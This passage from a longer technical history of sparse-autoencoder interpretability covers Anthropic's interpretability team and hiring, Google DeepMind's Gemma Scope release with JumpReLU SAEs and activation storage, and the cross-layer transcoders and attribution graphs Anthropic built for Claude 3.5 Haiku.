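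The largest group of members worked in San Francisco, and the others worked in Boston, New York, Seattle and London. They had come from neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualization and software engineering. Anthropic was mainly looking for generalists who could do both research and engineering. According to Strad, the researchers in the accompanying video also valued breadth over deep skill in one speciality, because their methods and the skills they needed kept changing.

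### The team in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has been vaguer about the team's size since then. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic joked that the team had spent "millions" and "tens of people" to find out what someone who knew no machine-learning theory would have assumed all along, that Claude plans ahead. He didn't say whether "tens of people" meant the whole team or only those on that project.

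The team grew by transfers inside the company as well as by outside hiring. Ameisen had fine-tuned Anthropic's production models before he moved to interpretability. He made the move after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, although he doubted at the time that the method would ever work on a real model. He was later the lead author of one of two papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic published in March 2025.

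By early 2026 Anthropic was advertising separate jobs for engineers and scientists. The *Research Engineer, Interpretability* job, advertised in January at $315,000 to $560,000 a year, was for people with at least five to ten years of experience building software and some experience of empirical AI research. The *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job, advertised in March at $350,000 to $850,000, was for people with a strong research record in any field and some work in interpretability.

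The scientist and engineering jobs overlap a great deal. Anthropic told prospective scientists that "every team member writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results". On the application form for scientists, it requests a link to publications and directs anyone without them to the engineering job, so the main difference between the two groups of applicants seems to be a publication record.

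Both jobs were in San Francisco, and Anthropic would consider remote work only for exceptional candidates. In 2024 it had been open to remote staff who spent about a quarter of their time in an office. The engineers' duties included building tools to help other Anthropic teams use interpretability to make models safer. The team also worked with the pretraining team on a project called Interpretability Architectures. Anthropic did not explain the project in the advertisement, but the name suggests an attempt to design models that are easier to interpret. Ameisen had called that idea "mostly like a dream" in 2025.

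### Who did what on the Sonnet dictionaries

The contributions statement in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is better evidence of what the work involved than job advertisements, which describe the people a company hopes to hire. It lists 14 of the 26 authors as having done some work on infrastructure, tools or core algorithms, although two of them only helped clean up the code. Nine of the 14 also worked on the analyses, which supports Anthropic's claim that people move between engineering and research.

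The mix of work varied a lot from person to person. Jack Lindsey ran scaling-law experiments, built the steering interface, led the steering experiments and wrote parts of five sections. Jonathan Marcus worked almost entirely on infrastructure. Adam Jermyn, Joshua Batson and Chris Olah contributed analysis, guidance and writing but did no infrastructure work.

Little of the work on data pipelines and distributed training is visible in the results. Marcus built the core of the orchestrator and the new shuffle, and Adly Templeton split the SAE across several chips. Tom Conerly and Templeton were mainly responsible for dealing with failed tests, and Templeton organized the software cleanup, which nine colleagues joined.

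GPU performance is a specialty of its own, because a slow step elsewhere leaves expensive chips idle. Conerly and Templeton optimized the loading of activations for this reason. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote GPU routines that skip zeros, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a variant of them in *Gemma Scope 2* to train dictionaries on Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models.

Andy Jones extended Anthropic's infrastructure so that researchers could record activations and inject modified ones, which all the causal experiments on Sonnet needed. Lindsey then built the steering interface with Marcus's help, and Conerly made it faster, which shortened the team's development cycle. Brian Chen and Adam Pearce built the part of the feature browser that readers see.

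Before the team trained its dictionaries on Sonnet's residual stream, Hoagy Cunningham ran small tests to check that this would work for Sonnet's architecture, since the 2023 study had used an MLP layer. Ameisen and Batson designed the test about the state where Kobe Bryant played, and Chen validated and extended it.

Reading latents by hand took more people than any of these tasks. Eight authors searched for the latents related to safety. Cunningham did the labelling for the survey of chemical elements, cities and other concepts. Jermyn noticed a family of latents for famous individuals, and Olah found one for geography. McDougall and colleagues used an automated system instead of human raters for *Gemma Scope 2*. Human raters could hardly have covered so many dictionaries, but the scrambled-model control of 2023 suggests that some human reading is still necessary.

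Writing and graphics took a surprising amount of work. Different people wrote the sections of the Sonnet paper, with Olah responsible for the introduction and discussion, and Shan Carter worked on many of the diagrams. For the Haiku papers, Ameisen told Latent Space, team members drew each illustration individually, first on a whiteboard and then in JavaScript, using tools that colleagues with long experience in data visualization had built. When somebody asked at a team meeting who had joined at least partly because of one of the team's papers, everyone raised a hand, so the graphics probably helped Anthropic recruit people as well as explain its research.

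On the Sonnet project, Carter managed the interpretability team, Tom Henighan led the dictionary-learning project, and Olah gave high-level research guidance. Each main section of the paper also had its own coordinator. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, online in January 2026, the manager handles hiring, careers and project execution, and works with a research lead who has no management duties. The manager's salary was $340,000 to $425,000, so the best-paid engineers could earn more than any manager hired on those terms.

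Anthropic was still hiring engineers and scientists at that time but had no open manager posts. It only invited managers to register their interest, and its list of vacancies, *Join our team*, included the same invitation in April.

### Why author counts mislead

All three laboratories publish the names of their authors, but those lists say little about how many people a project needed.

| Project | Authors | Reason for caution |
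|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 26 | The whole interpretability team had 18 members three weeks later |
| OpenAI's autoencoder on GPT-4 (2024) | 9 | Two of the nine were the leaders of the Superalignment team |
| Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) | 10 | The reference list of *Gemma Scope 2* names only five of them |
| Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | 27 | Seven have the mark of a core contributor |
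| Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) | 6 | One person led the bulk of the work, on inherited code |

Eighteen people are on the author lists of both the Sonnet paper and Anthropic's Haiku study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The team also had eighteen members in June 2024, which may not be a coincidence. The other eight people on the Sonnet list had mostly searched for safety-related latents or helped with images, work for which a team might borrow colleagues. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability researchers worked closely with other teams, especially the one on alignment.

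Nine names on the Haiku list are new. If all nine were hires, the team had grown by half in less than a year. Some may have been colleagues on loan from other teams, though, and Anthropic has not published a list of the team's members.

The citation that Templeton and colleagues recommend for their own work lists 22 authors, leaving out four of the people who had looked for safety-related latents. An author count taken from a bibliography will therefore differ from one taken from the title page.

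The author lists also omit people whose work was essential. Templeton and colleagues thank the teams that trained Sonnet and the team that supported the computing cluster, but list no one as an author for that work. OpenAI's list of nine authors omits a colleague who improved an early version of the activation-loading code and another who wrote an early visualization tool.

*Gemma Scope 2* is the extreme case. Callum McDougall, who had been an author on both Anthropic papers, led the writing and most of the project. He could do this because Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma had already designed most of the training code for the first *Gemma Scope*, with significant contributions from Arthur Conmy. Senthooran Rajamanoharan had developed the type of SAE it used, and Lewis Smith had written the tutorial that McDougall adapted. Varma and Smith are not among the six authors, and neither are the three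 people who helped put interactive demonstrations on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents.

With this help, six authors covered every layer of five models, while Anthropic's 26 had covered one point in one model. This difference doesn't show that the Google DeepMind team was many times more productive, because Templeton and colleagues spent much of their effort interpreting Sonnet's latents, whereas McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for other people to interpret. McDougall and colleagues also had far less new infrastructure to design, although they considered the engineering harder than for the first release because some of the new dictionaries span several layers.

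### Are engineers what the field lacks?

In 2025, Ameisen made a fuller case for engineering than Anthropic had in its recruitment post. He told Latent Space that "having the research idea is not the hardest part" of fine-tuning and, to a certain extent, of interpretability. He said few researchers can hand an idea to someone else and wait three months for the result. The most productive ones quickly find the shortest way to test their own ideas, which he considered largely a matter of engineering skill. Asked what was holding the field back, he said it needed more people and faster work. He saw no lack of ideas and pointed to clear gaps such as attention and longer prompts.

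But knowing that nobody can explain attention well is different from knowing how to explain it. Three weeks before the recruitment post, Templeton and colleagues had divided the weaknesses of their work into superficial ones and fundamental ones that "require novel research". They listed only one superficial weakness, the lack of images and chats in their training data, which engineers could fix with a better dataset and another run.

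More engineering might not fix the remaining problems. Templeton and colleagues expected many attention features to be in superposition across attention heads, which an SAE does not disentangle. They worried that interference between a model's weights would make circuits hard to understand even with good features. They also thought it plausible that some features are multidimensional shapes, which a dictionary of single directions could at best approximate. Even a complete list of correct features might be too long for people to make sense of.

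The most serious problem for the view that engineering is the bottleneck is the lack of a good measure of dictionary quality. Nobody can tell whether a dictionary has improved as confidently as an engineer can tell whether a shuffle has become faster. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still found no consensus on a reliable metric. They had also become less excited about research into new SAE designs and more interested in using dictionaries for circuits and practical problems.

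One reply is that engineering determines how many ideas a team can test. For example, the change to the sparsity penalty that Anthropic considered its most important in April 2024 adds only one factor to the loss. Trenton Bricken proposed it and first tried it in a related project. Conerly and Templeton then had to verify that it helped, which took much more code than the change itself. The team kept its baseline SAEs for this kind of test.

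Ameisen said that by 2025 the team could go from a prompt to an explanation of the model's answer in minutes. He believed that colleagues had produced a follow-up study of one jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) in days. This speed helps as long as researchers can recognize a good result, which is harder when better scores accompany worse latents, as happened when Anthropic tried a penalty meant to reduce shrinkage.

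Small groups have also contributed ideas without much engineering, as the parallel study of sparse autoencoders in 2023 showed. Ameisen himself pointed out that people can study open models without a large cluster, sometimes on a laptop. Salaries are weak evidence that scientific skill is scarcer than engineering skill, since Anthropic offered its best-paid interpretability scientists up to $290,000 a year more than its best-paid engineers. But those ranges also reflect seniority and competing offers, so they are not a direct measure of scarcity.

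Engineering seems to limit how soon a laboratory can study a new model at scale, particularly the first time. Once the code exists, as with *Gemma Scope 2*, a few people can do much more. More engineers can help test whether the resulting latents describe the model's own computation, but someone still has to think of the right test.

### Coding agents and the engineering load

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with limited supervision, could change this balance. Much of what the Sonnet team built was plots, web interfaces and tools for launching jobs, which an agent might write much faster than a person. Agents would probably help less with deciding what a good latent is. In 2025 Ameisen expected that Claude would eventually write, review and deploy code, but he was explaining why people need to understand such models and did not discuss the effect on his own team.

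There appears to be no public evidence yet that coding agents have changed whom interpretability teams hire or how much engineering work they have. Two Anthropic job advertisements from early 2026 did not mention coding agents as part of the work. The company still wanted engineers with years of experience building software, for tasks such as collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations. In June 2026 OpenAI also still expected its interpretability researchers to build infrastructure.

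Job advertisements can be out of date, though. In both of these, Anthropic still described its March 2025 study of Haiku as "our most recent work", and the example projects for engineers included Garcon, a tool the team had finished years earlier. Anthropic may have reused old text. A contributions statement recording which parts of a project's code were written by agents would be much better evidence.

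## July 2024: Google DeepMind builds on open Gemma models

Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their largest sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models that outsiders could not run. On July 31, 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a free set of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The set covers every layer of the versions with roughly 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version.

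### Why the team chose open models

A small research group can easily make a steering vector or train a probe (a simple classifier that detects one property in a model's activations), but SAEs for a modern model are expensive and hard to train. Lieberum and colleagues thought this was limiting what researchers outside industry could attempt. Nobody else could build on Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest dictionaries, because they were trained on proprietary models.

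The team also wanted people to study circuits. Most SAEs for modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer. Such an SAE can show that a concept is present, but not which attention or MLP layer wrote it or which later layer used it. So the team trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called Gemma 2 a "sweet spot" in size, small enough for academics to work with and large enough to behave in interesting ways. They hoped it would become the standard choice for outside interpretability research, which would also benefit Google by drawing researchers to its models.

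The Gemma models are smaller than frontier models, so the release cannot help anyone study a behaviour that appears only in models larger than 27B. Even at 27B, it covers too few layers for tracing a circuit from start to finish. The team had previously studied a larger in-house model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, to learn how it converts its answer to a multiple-choice question into the corresponding letter.

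Google DeepMind appears to have published no dictionary for Gemini, its commercial model. Shah and colleagues list the team's interpretability work on Gemma and Chinchilla, but mention Gemini only in connection with other safety research. Work on Gemini involves details that the company cannot publish, and reading activations from its heavily optimized serving code requires separate engineering. The main published example of interpretability work on Gemini, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), uses probes, a simpler tool, to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes were cost-effective, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

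Interpretability was one of three "big bets" for the AGI safety group at Google DeepMind, along with human oversight of advanced AI and tests for dangerous capabilities. In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an author wrote that any count from 30 to 50 people was defensible for the group's alignment and frontier safety teams. The interpretability team made up only part of that count.

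### JumpReLU and a penalty on the count

The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* use a design that the team had published two weeks earlier in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). It replaces ReLU with a function that has a threshold θ, which training sets separately for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a latent's score is about 3 when its concept is present and sometimes reaches 0.5 when the concept is absent. A ReLU lets the 0.5 through as a false activation. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.5 removes the false activation but also cuts the true value from 3 to 2.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 turns the 0.5 into 0 and leaves the 3 unchanged.

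The loss penalizes the number of active latents, written ‖f‖₀, instead of the sum of their values:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

In the first section's example, the SAE could describe an activation with two latents and a squared error of 0.08, or copy it exactly with four. With λ at 0.1, the new loss is 0.08 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.28 for the two latents and 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 for the exact copy. The two latents keep their best values, 3 and 2, because smaller values no longer reduce the penalty.

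Earlier SAEs had avoided this penalty because a count provides no useful gradient. On any one token, a tiny change to θ almost never switches a latent on or off, so the loss does not move. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that the average loss over many tokens does move. Raising θ slightly turns the latent off on the few tokens whose scores lie just above it. The squared error on those tokens usually rises, while the penalty falls by λ for each one. The average loss therefore changes with θ at the rate

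(I − λ) × p(θ)

where I is the average rise in squared error when the latent switches off on a token whose score is exactly θ, and p(θ) is the density of scores at that point. Training raises the threshold when I is below λ and lowers it when I is above λ. It settles where a borderline activation removes exactly λ of squared error. In the simplest case, a latent whose direction has length one and overlaps with no other active latent, dropping a value of θ adds θ² to the error. The threshold then settles at the square root of λ, so a λ of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.5.

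The program estimates I and p(θ) from the tokens in each batch whose scores fall within a narrow window around θ. A wide window biases the estimate, while a very narrow one contains so few tokens that the thresholds may not train at all. The team found that one window width worked well across layers and sites. The penalty affects only the thresholds, and the SAE's other weights train only to reduce the reconstruction error.

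Unlike TopK, JumpReLU can use more latents on a complicated token than on a simple one. It also turns each latent on or off separately, so chips that hold different latents don't have to compare scores to find the highest k, as they had to for OpenAI's largest SAE.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with 131,072 latents at three layers. At the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. They called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" on existing methods. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but each SAE had fewer than 80 of them.

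Five people also rated 405 latents without knowing which design each came from, and found the three designs about equally interpretable. With 135 latents per design, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference. In an automated test, Gemini Flash wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and used them to predict the latents' activity. The three designs again scored similarly, while an SAE with random weights scored much lower.

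That baseline is weaker than the one Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, when they scrambled the language model itself. A comparison with random SAE weights shows that training the SAE matters, but not that its latents reflect something Gemma learned. Gemini Flash also made its predictions on the same texts it had read when writing the descriptions, so descriptions that fit only those texts may have raised the scores.

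### Twenty pebibytes of activations

The main release covers three sites in each of the 2B model's 26 layers and the 9B model's 42 layers, or 204 sites in all. Two dictionary sizes at each site make 408 SAEs. The team trained several versions of each with different values of λ, bringing the total to over 2,000.

| Model | Where | Latents per SAE | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 layers, three sites each | 16,384 and 65,536 | 4 billion and 8 billion |
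| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 layers, three sites each | 16,384 and 131,072 | 4 billion and 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Residual stream, three layers each | About 1 million | 16 billion |
| Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream, three layers | 131,072 | 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Residual stream, three layers | 16,384 and 131,072 | 4 billion and 8 billion |

The table leaves out a few extra sizes that the team made at one middle layer of the 2B and 9B models for research on feature splitting.

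An activation from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and the team stored each number in four bytes. For one site, the storage is

8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes, or about 104 TiB

The token numbers for the same text would take up only 32 gigabytes. The 126 sites of the 9B model need 104 TiB each, or nearly 13 PiB together (a pebibyte is 1,024 TiB). Lieberum and colleagues report about 17 PiB for all sites in both smaller models. Adding the longer runs, the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens brings the total to about 20 PiB.

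The alternative was to keep only the text and run Gemma again whenever an SAE needed activations. For an SAE with 131,072 latents near the top of the 9-billion-parameter model, regenerating the activations would take roughly three times as much computation as training the SAE. One pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 18 billion per token. The SAE has about 0.94 billion weights, and training it takes about six operations per weight, or 5.6 billion per token.

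The team trained roughly ten SAEs per site and would have had to regenerate the same activations many times without storage. Once activations are stored, a single pass through Gemma can supply every SAE at every site. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They did not publish the prices behind this estimate and noted that the exact ratio depends on the model and the infrastructure.

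Regenerating activations can still be the better choice when disk space is limited or the disks are too slow, or when researchers know every setting in advance and can train all the SAEs together during one pass through the model. The Gemma team wanted to be able to try new values of λ and retrain SAEs whenever it liked, and storing the activations made that possible.

The release post puts the team's compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used by a larger model to generate training targets for Gemma 2 9B. The technical report puts it at over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The figures are compatible if Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute to train than GPT-3. Neither figure separates the compute used to run Gemma from the compute used to train SAEs.

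The published step time can be used to estimate how much computation the release saved other groups. At 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, training an SAE with 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on eight of Google's older TPU chips. Training one such SAE for each site in the 9B model would take about 1,000 chip-days, counting only one value of λ and no failed runs.

### Feeding and splitting the training jobs

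During that day, the SAE reads its whole 104 TiB from disk. Five SAEs at the same site with different values of λ would read the same data five times. The team avoided this with servers that sit between the disks and the training jobs:

1. Each server is responsible for one continuous slice of a site's data and keeps a number of batches from it in memory.
2. All the training jobs for that site request their batches from the same servers.
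3. The servers keep loading new data, which replaces the oldest batches in memory.
4. Each job records which batches it has processed. If a crash or a wide SAE puts a job behind, the servers go through the dataset again and supply what it missed.

The disadvantage is that jobs running at different speeds may process different data, or the same data in a different order, which makes comparisons between SAEs slightly less clean. Lieberum and colleagues considered the efficiency gain well worth it.

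The team also had to decide how to divide the training of each SAE among the chips. In data sharding, every chip holds a full copy of the SAE and processes part of the batch, and the chips then add up their gradients. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, that means combining about 940 million numbers at every step. In tensor sharding, each chip holds a block of latents, and the chips only add up their parts of the reconstruction, which is 3,584 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens, or about 15 million in all. By this count, tensor sharding moves 1/64 as much data between chips.

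For small SAEs, loading activations from the host computer takes longer than the training step itself. Tensor sharding makes this worse because every chip needs every activation, while data sharding sends each chip only its own part of the batch. The team therefore used data sharding as much as possible for SAEs with 16,384 latents and tensor sharding for all the larger ones. It generally recommends just enough data sharding to make loading a batch slightly faster than training on it.

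Google DeepMind put much less effort into shuffling than Anthropic, which had built a multi-pass shuffle for its whole dataset. The Gemma team shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, each bucket mixes activations from roughly 1,000 pieces of text, which breaks up long runs of similar activations but does not mix the whole dataset. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not check this systematically. The guess is plausible if neighbouring documents in the dataset were already unrelated. If it is right, Anthropic's thorough shuffle may have helped training little, but neither laboratory has published a comparison.

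The team also had no time to tune each of the hundreds of SAEs it trained. Activation sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so the team rescaled the activations from each site by a constant, much as Anthropic had done for Sonnet. It could then use the same learning rate and window width for every run. After training, it folded the constants into the SAEs' weights so users can apply the SAEs directly to Gemma's activations.

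### How well the dictionaries work

Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on several kinds of text. Reconstructions harmed Gemma's predictions least on mathematics problems, perhaps because these are so formulaic. They harmed predictions most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. An SAE's average quality may therefore be a poor guide for studying how Gemma handles other languages.

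The SAEs mostly worked on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, although the team had trained nearly all of them on the base model, which only continues text. On 1,024 responses from the chat model, the base model's SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained for the chat model, but they left noticeably more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE that misses those new features would have a larger reconstruction error but add little loss. This is a problem for safety research because features specific to chat may include the ones researchers most want to find.

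Users can also run the SAEs and Gemma with two-byte numbers instead of four-byte ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. This halves the memory needed for the weights, which helps users who want to insert several SAEs into a model at once.

The team also trained one set of transcoders on the 2B model. Transcoders suit circuit research better than SAEs because they imitate an MLP layer's computation. At the same sparsity, however, these transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than the MLP SAEs did, whereas an earlier study of GPT-2 small had found the opposite. The team's possible explanations included that transcoders work less well on larger or newer models, that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders, and that one of the two studies had errors in its code.

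### What people did with the release

Researchers had already released SAEs for open models, but mostly for small, old ones such as GPT-2 small, or for a few layers of newer ones such as Mistral 7B. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the "real test" of their SAEs was how much research they made possible. They hoped to train the SAEs once so that other groups would not have to train their own.

ARENA, a course that trains people for AI safety research, used Gemma Scope's SAEs in its teaching material, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's post on the successor it released in December 2025. Even after the successor came out, Neuronpedia advised beginners to start with its interactive demo of the original release.

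There is less evidence about research. In its announcement of *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team credited the 2024 SAEs with enabling work on hallucination, identifying secrets that a model knows, and training safer models. The team chose these examples itself and gave no figures for the number of studies or the compute saved. Citations aren't a reliable measure of use either, because a paper may cite the report without relying on the SAEs. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), for example, cites the report when defining a JumpReLU SAE.

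The announcement also says that a new training method fixes "certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". Outside researchers can look for such flaws much more easily if they can run the SAEs on any text they choose. However, the team did not release its training text or code, so other groups could test the SAEs but not reproduce them exactly.

Covering every layer and sublayer is the least supported part of the investment. The team had justified it mainly by the needs of circuit research, which is not among the three areas that Google DeepMind highlighted. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team advises people who study circuits to use transcoders, and people looking for particular concepts to use residual stream SAEs at a few layers. Neither group needs the SAEs on attention and MLP outputs, which made up two thirds of the main 2024 release.

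Outside groups probably still saved a lot of compute, since training even one residual stream SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes eight chips for a day and about 100 TiB of disk. Google DeepMind evidently considered the release useful enough to build a larger successor, even though it had by then made SAE research a lower priority.

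## March 2025: how attribution graphs were built for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Templeton and colleagues could list latents that helped Claude 3 Sonnet name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, but they could not tell whether the Los Angeles latent had helped activate the California one. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing such connections. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which latents influenced which others as the model predicted the next token for one prompt. The team developed the method on an 18-layer research model and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model.

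### From lists of features to connections

Training SAEs at more layers would not have been enough to trace how latents affect one another, because an MLP layer lies between one layer's residual stream and the next. An SAE latent usually involves a very large number of that MLP layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. How much one latent affects a later one depends on how close each of those neurons is to switching on, which depends on the rest of the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that researchers end up either with circuits too large to follow or with results that mix what is true of one input with what is true in general.

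They proposed using transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input x and learns to predict that layer's output y:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = Df + b

The latents now do the work of the neurons, so researchers no longer have to trace effects through the neurons. If latent s writes to the residual stream and latent t reads from it in a later layer, the direct effect of s on t is

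(value of s) × (decoder direction of s · encoder direction of t)

The value changes with the text, while the dot product stays the same. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B did less well a month later, so the result may not hold for every model.

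Single-layer transcoders still leave a lot of repetition. In many models the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, which drowns out older information unless later layers write it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Anthropic's single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which shows only that the model retained information about Copenhagen.

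*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, October 2024) had introduced a tool for features that persist in this way. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE or transcoder whose latents are shared between several layers, so one latent can represent a concept that persists through ten of them. Researchers can also train one crosscoder on two models to compare them. The note was preliminary, and crosscoders are awkward for tracing circuits. Tracing a circuit requires a definite order of computation, and a latent that reads from all layers at once has no definite place in that order. The team therefore kept the shared outputs but let each latent read from only one layer.

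### The cross-layer transcoder

The resulting design, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), is the basis of the method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let xˡ be the residual stream at layer l and yˡ the output of that layer's MLP. Then

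aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹→ˡa¹ + D²→ˡa² + … + Dˡ→ˡaˡ

The first line gives the values of layer l's latents. The second adds up the contributions of all latents in layers 1 to l, where each D is a decoder matrix from one layer to another. In an 18-layer model, a latent in layer 3 has sixteen decoder directions, one for each layer from 3 to 18. The loss, summed over layers and latents, is

L = Σ ‖yˡ − ŷˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

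Here aᵢ is the value of latent i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder directions, and c is a constant the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active latents and puts little pressure on strong ones to shrink. Ameisen and colleagues found this combination modestly better than the alternatives they tried.

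They trained dictionaries from 300,000 latents upward on both models. The table shows the largest.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average latents active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training data | Pretraining data | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |

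The fine-tuning data matter because Anthropic had trained its Sonnet dictionaries without any conversations in the format Claude's users see. The Haiku dictionary is slightly smaller than the largest Sonnet one, and its latents must cover every layer instead of one. The Haiku team also planned less formally than the Sonnet team, choosing the number of training steps and the learning rate from rough estimates based on earlier experiments.

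### Why depth is expensive

Suppose a model has L layers, the CLT has N latents per layer, and an activation has d numbers. Every encoder or decoder matrix then has N × d weights. There are L encoders, one for each layer. Latents in the first layer need L decoders, those in the second need L − 1, and so on down to one for the last layer. The number of decoders is

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

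Including encoders, the CLT has L(L + 3)/2 matrices, while separate transcoders for each layer have only 2L. The table compares these counts at two depths.

| | 18 layers | 36 layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT encoders | 18 | 36 | 2 times |
| CLT decoders | 171 | 666 | 3.9 times |
| All CLT matrices | 189 | 702 | 3.7 times |
| All matrices, single-layer transcoders | 36 | 72 | 2 times |

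With 18 layers, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has about five times as many weights as single-layer transcoders with the same number of latents, and with 36 layers almost ten times as many. Anthropic's 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers and 153 decoders. Doubling the depth while keeping the number of latents per layer fixed also doubles the total number of latents. If the total stays fixed, the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to depth.

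Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute for two open Gemma 2 models:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, at 50% efficiency | About 210 | About 3,844 |

The larger run needs about 18 times as many operations because it has about six times as many weights and three times as many training tokens. It has six times as many weights because it has 2.5 times as many latents, its activations are 1.56 times as long (3,584 numbers against 2,304), and it has 1.55 times as many matrices per latent, since the model has 42 layers instead of 26. The CLT for Gemma 2 9B would have about 400 billion weights, more than forty times as many as the model itself.

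Anthropic has not published the compute for the Haiku run, or Haiku's width and depth. The run had six times as many latents and over five times as many tokens as the Gemma 2 9B estimate, a combined factor of 32. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, training would have taken about 123,000 GPU hours, or five days on 1,000 GPUs. The true figure could be well above or below that.

Communication between chips grows even faster than arithmetic. As in the work on Sonnet, each chip holds a block of latents, and the chips add up their parts of the prediction. Each chip uses the same fraction of its memory for weights with either kind of transcoder, so it does the same amount of arithmetic per batch. But in a CLT, the chips must add up predictions for every layer instead of one, which multiplies the data each chip sends by the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues advise anyone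 training a CLT to spend more time optimizing network communication.

They also described ways to reduce computation that they had not tried. Skipping the arithmetic on inactive latents, as OpenAI had done for its GPT-4 autoencoder, could in principle cut a CLT's computation by a factor of up to L/2. Communication would then be even more likely to limit training speed.

Anthropic tested whether shuffling the activations matters, a question Google DeepMind had left open. Training on unshuffled activations gave significantly worse results, so Anthropic shuffled individual tokens throughout the dataset. The researchers suspected that a partial shuffle like Google DeepMind's would work just as well but did not report a comparison.

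For the same training compute, CLTs matched or outperformed single-layer transcoders, depending on the measure. They had extra weights, but they needed far fewer latents to reach the same quality. Ameisen and colleagues still expected other groups to find interesting results with single-layer transcoders, or even with a model's raw neurons.

### The replacement model

Once the CLT is trained, researchers can replace all the model's MLP layers with it and leave the attention layers unchanged. Anthropic calls the result the replacement model. Running it is a demanding test of the CLT, because errors in earlier layers distort the activations that later layers receive, and the CLT was not trained on such activations.

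The replacement model built from the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original research model in 50% of cases, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The test excluded trivial cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The researchers give no such figure for Haiku, whose dictionary had almost twice the reconstruction error.

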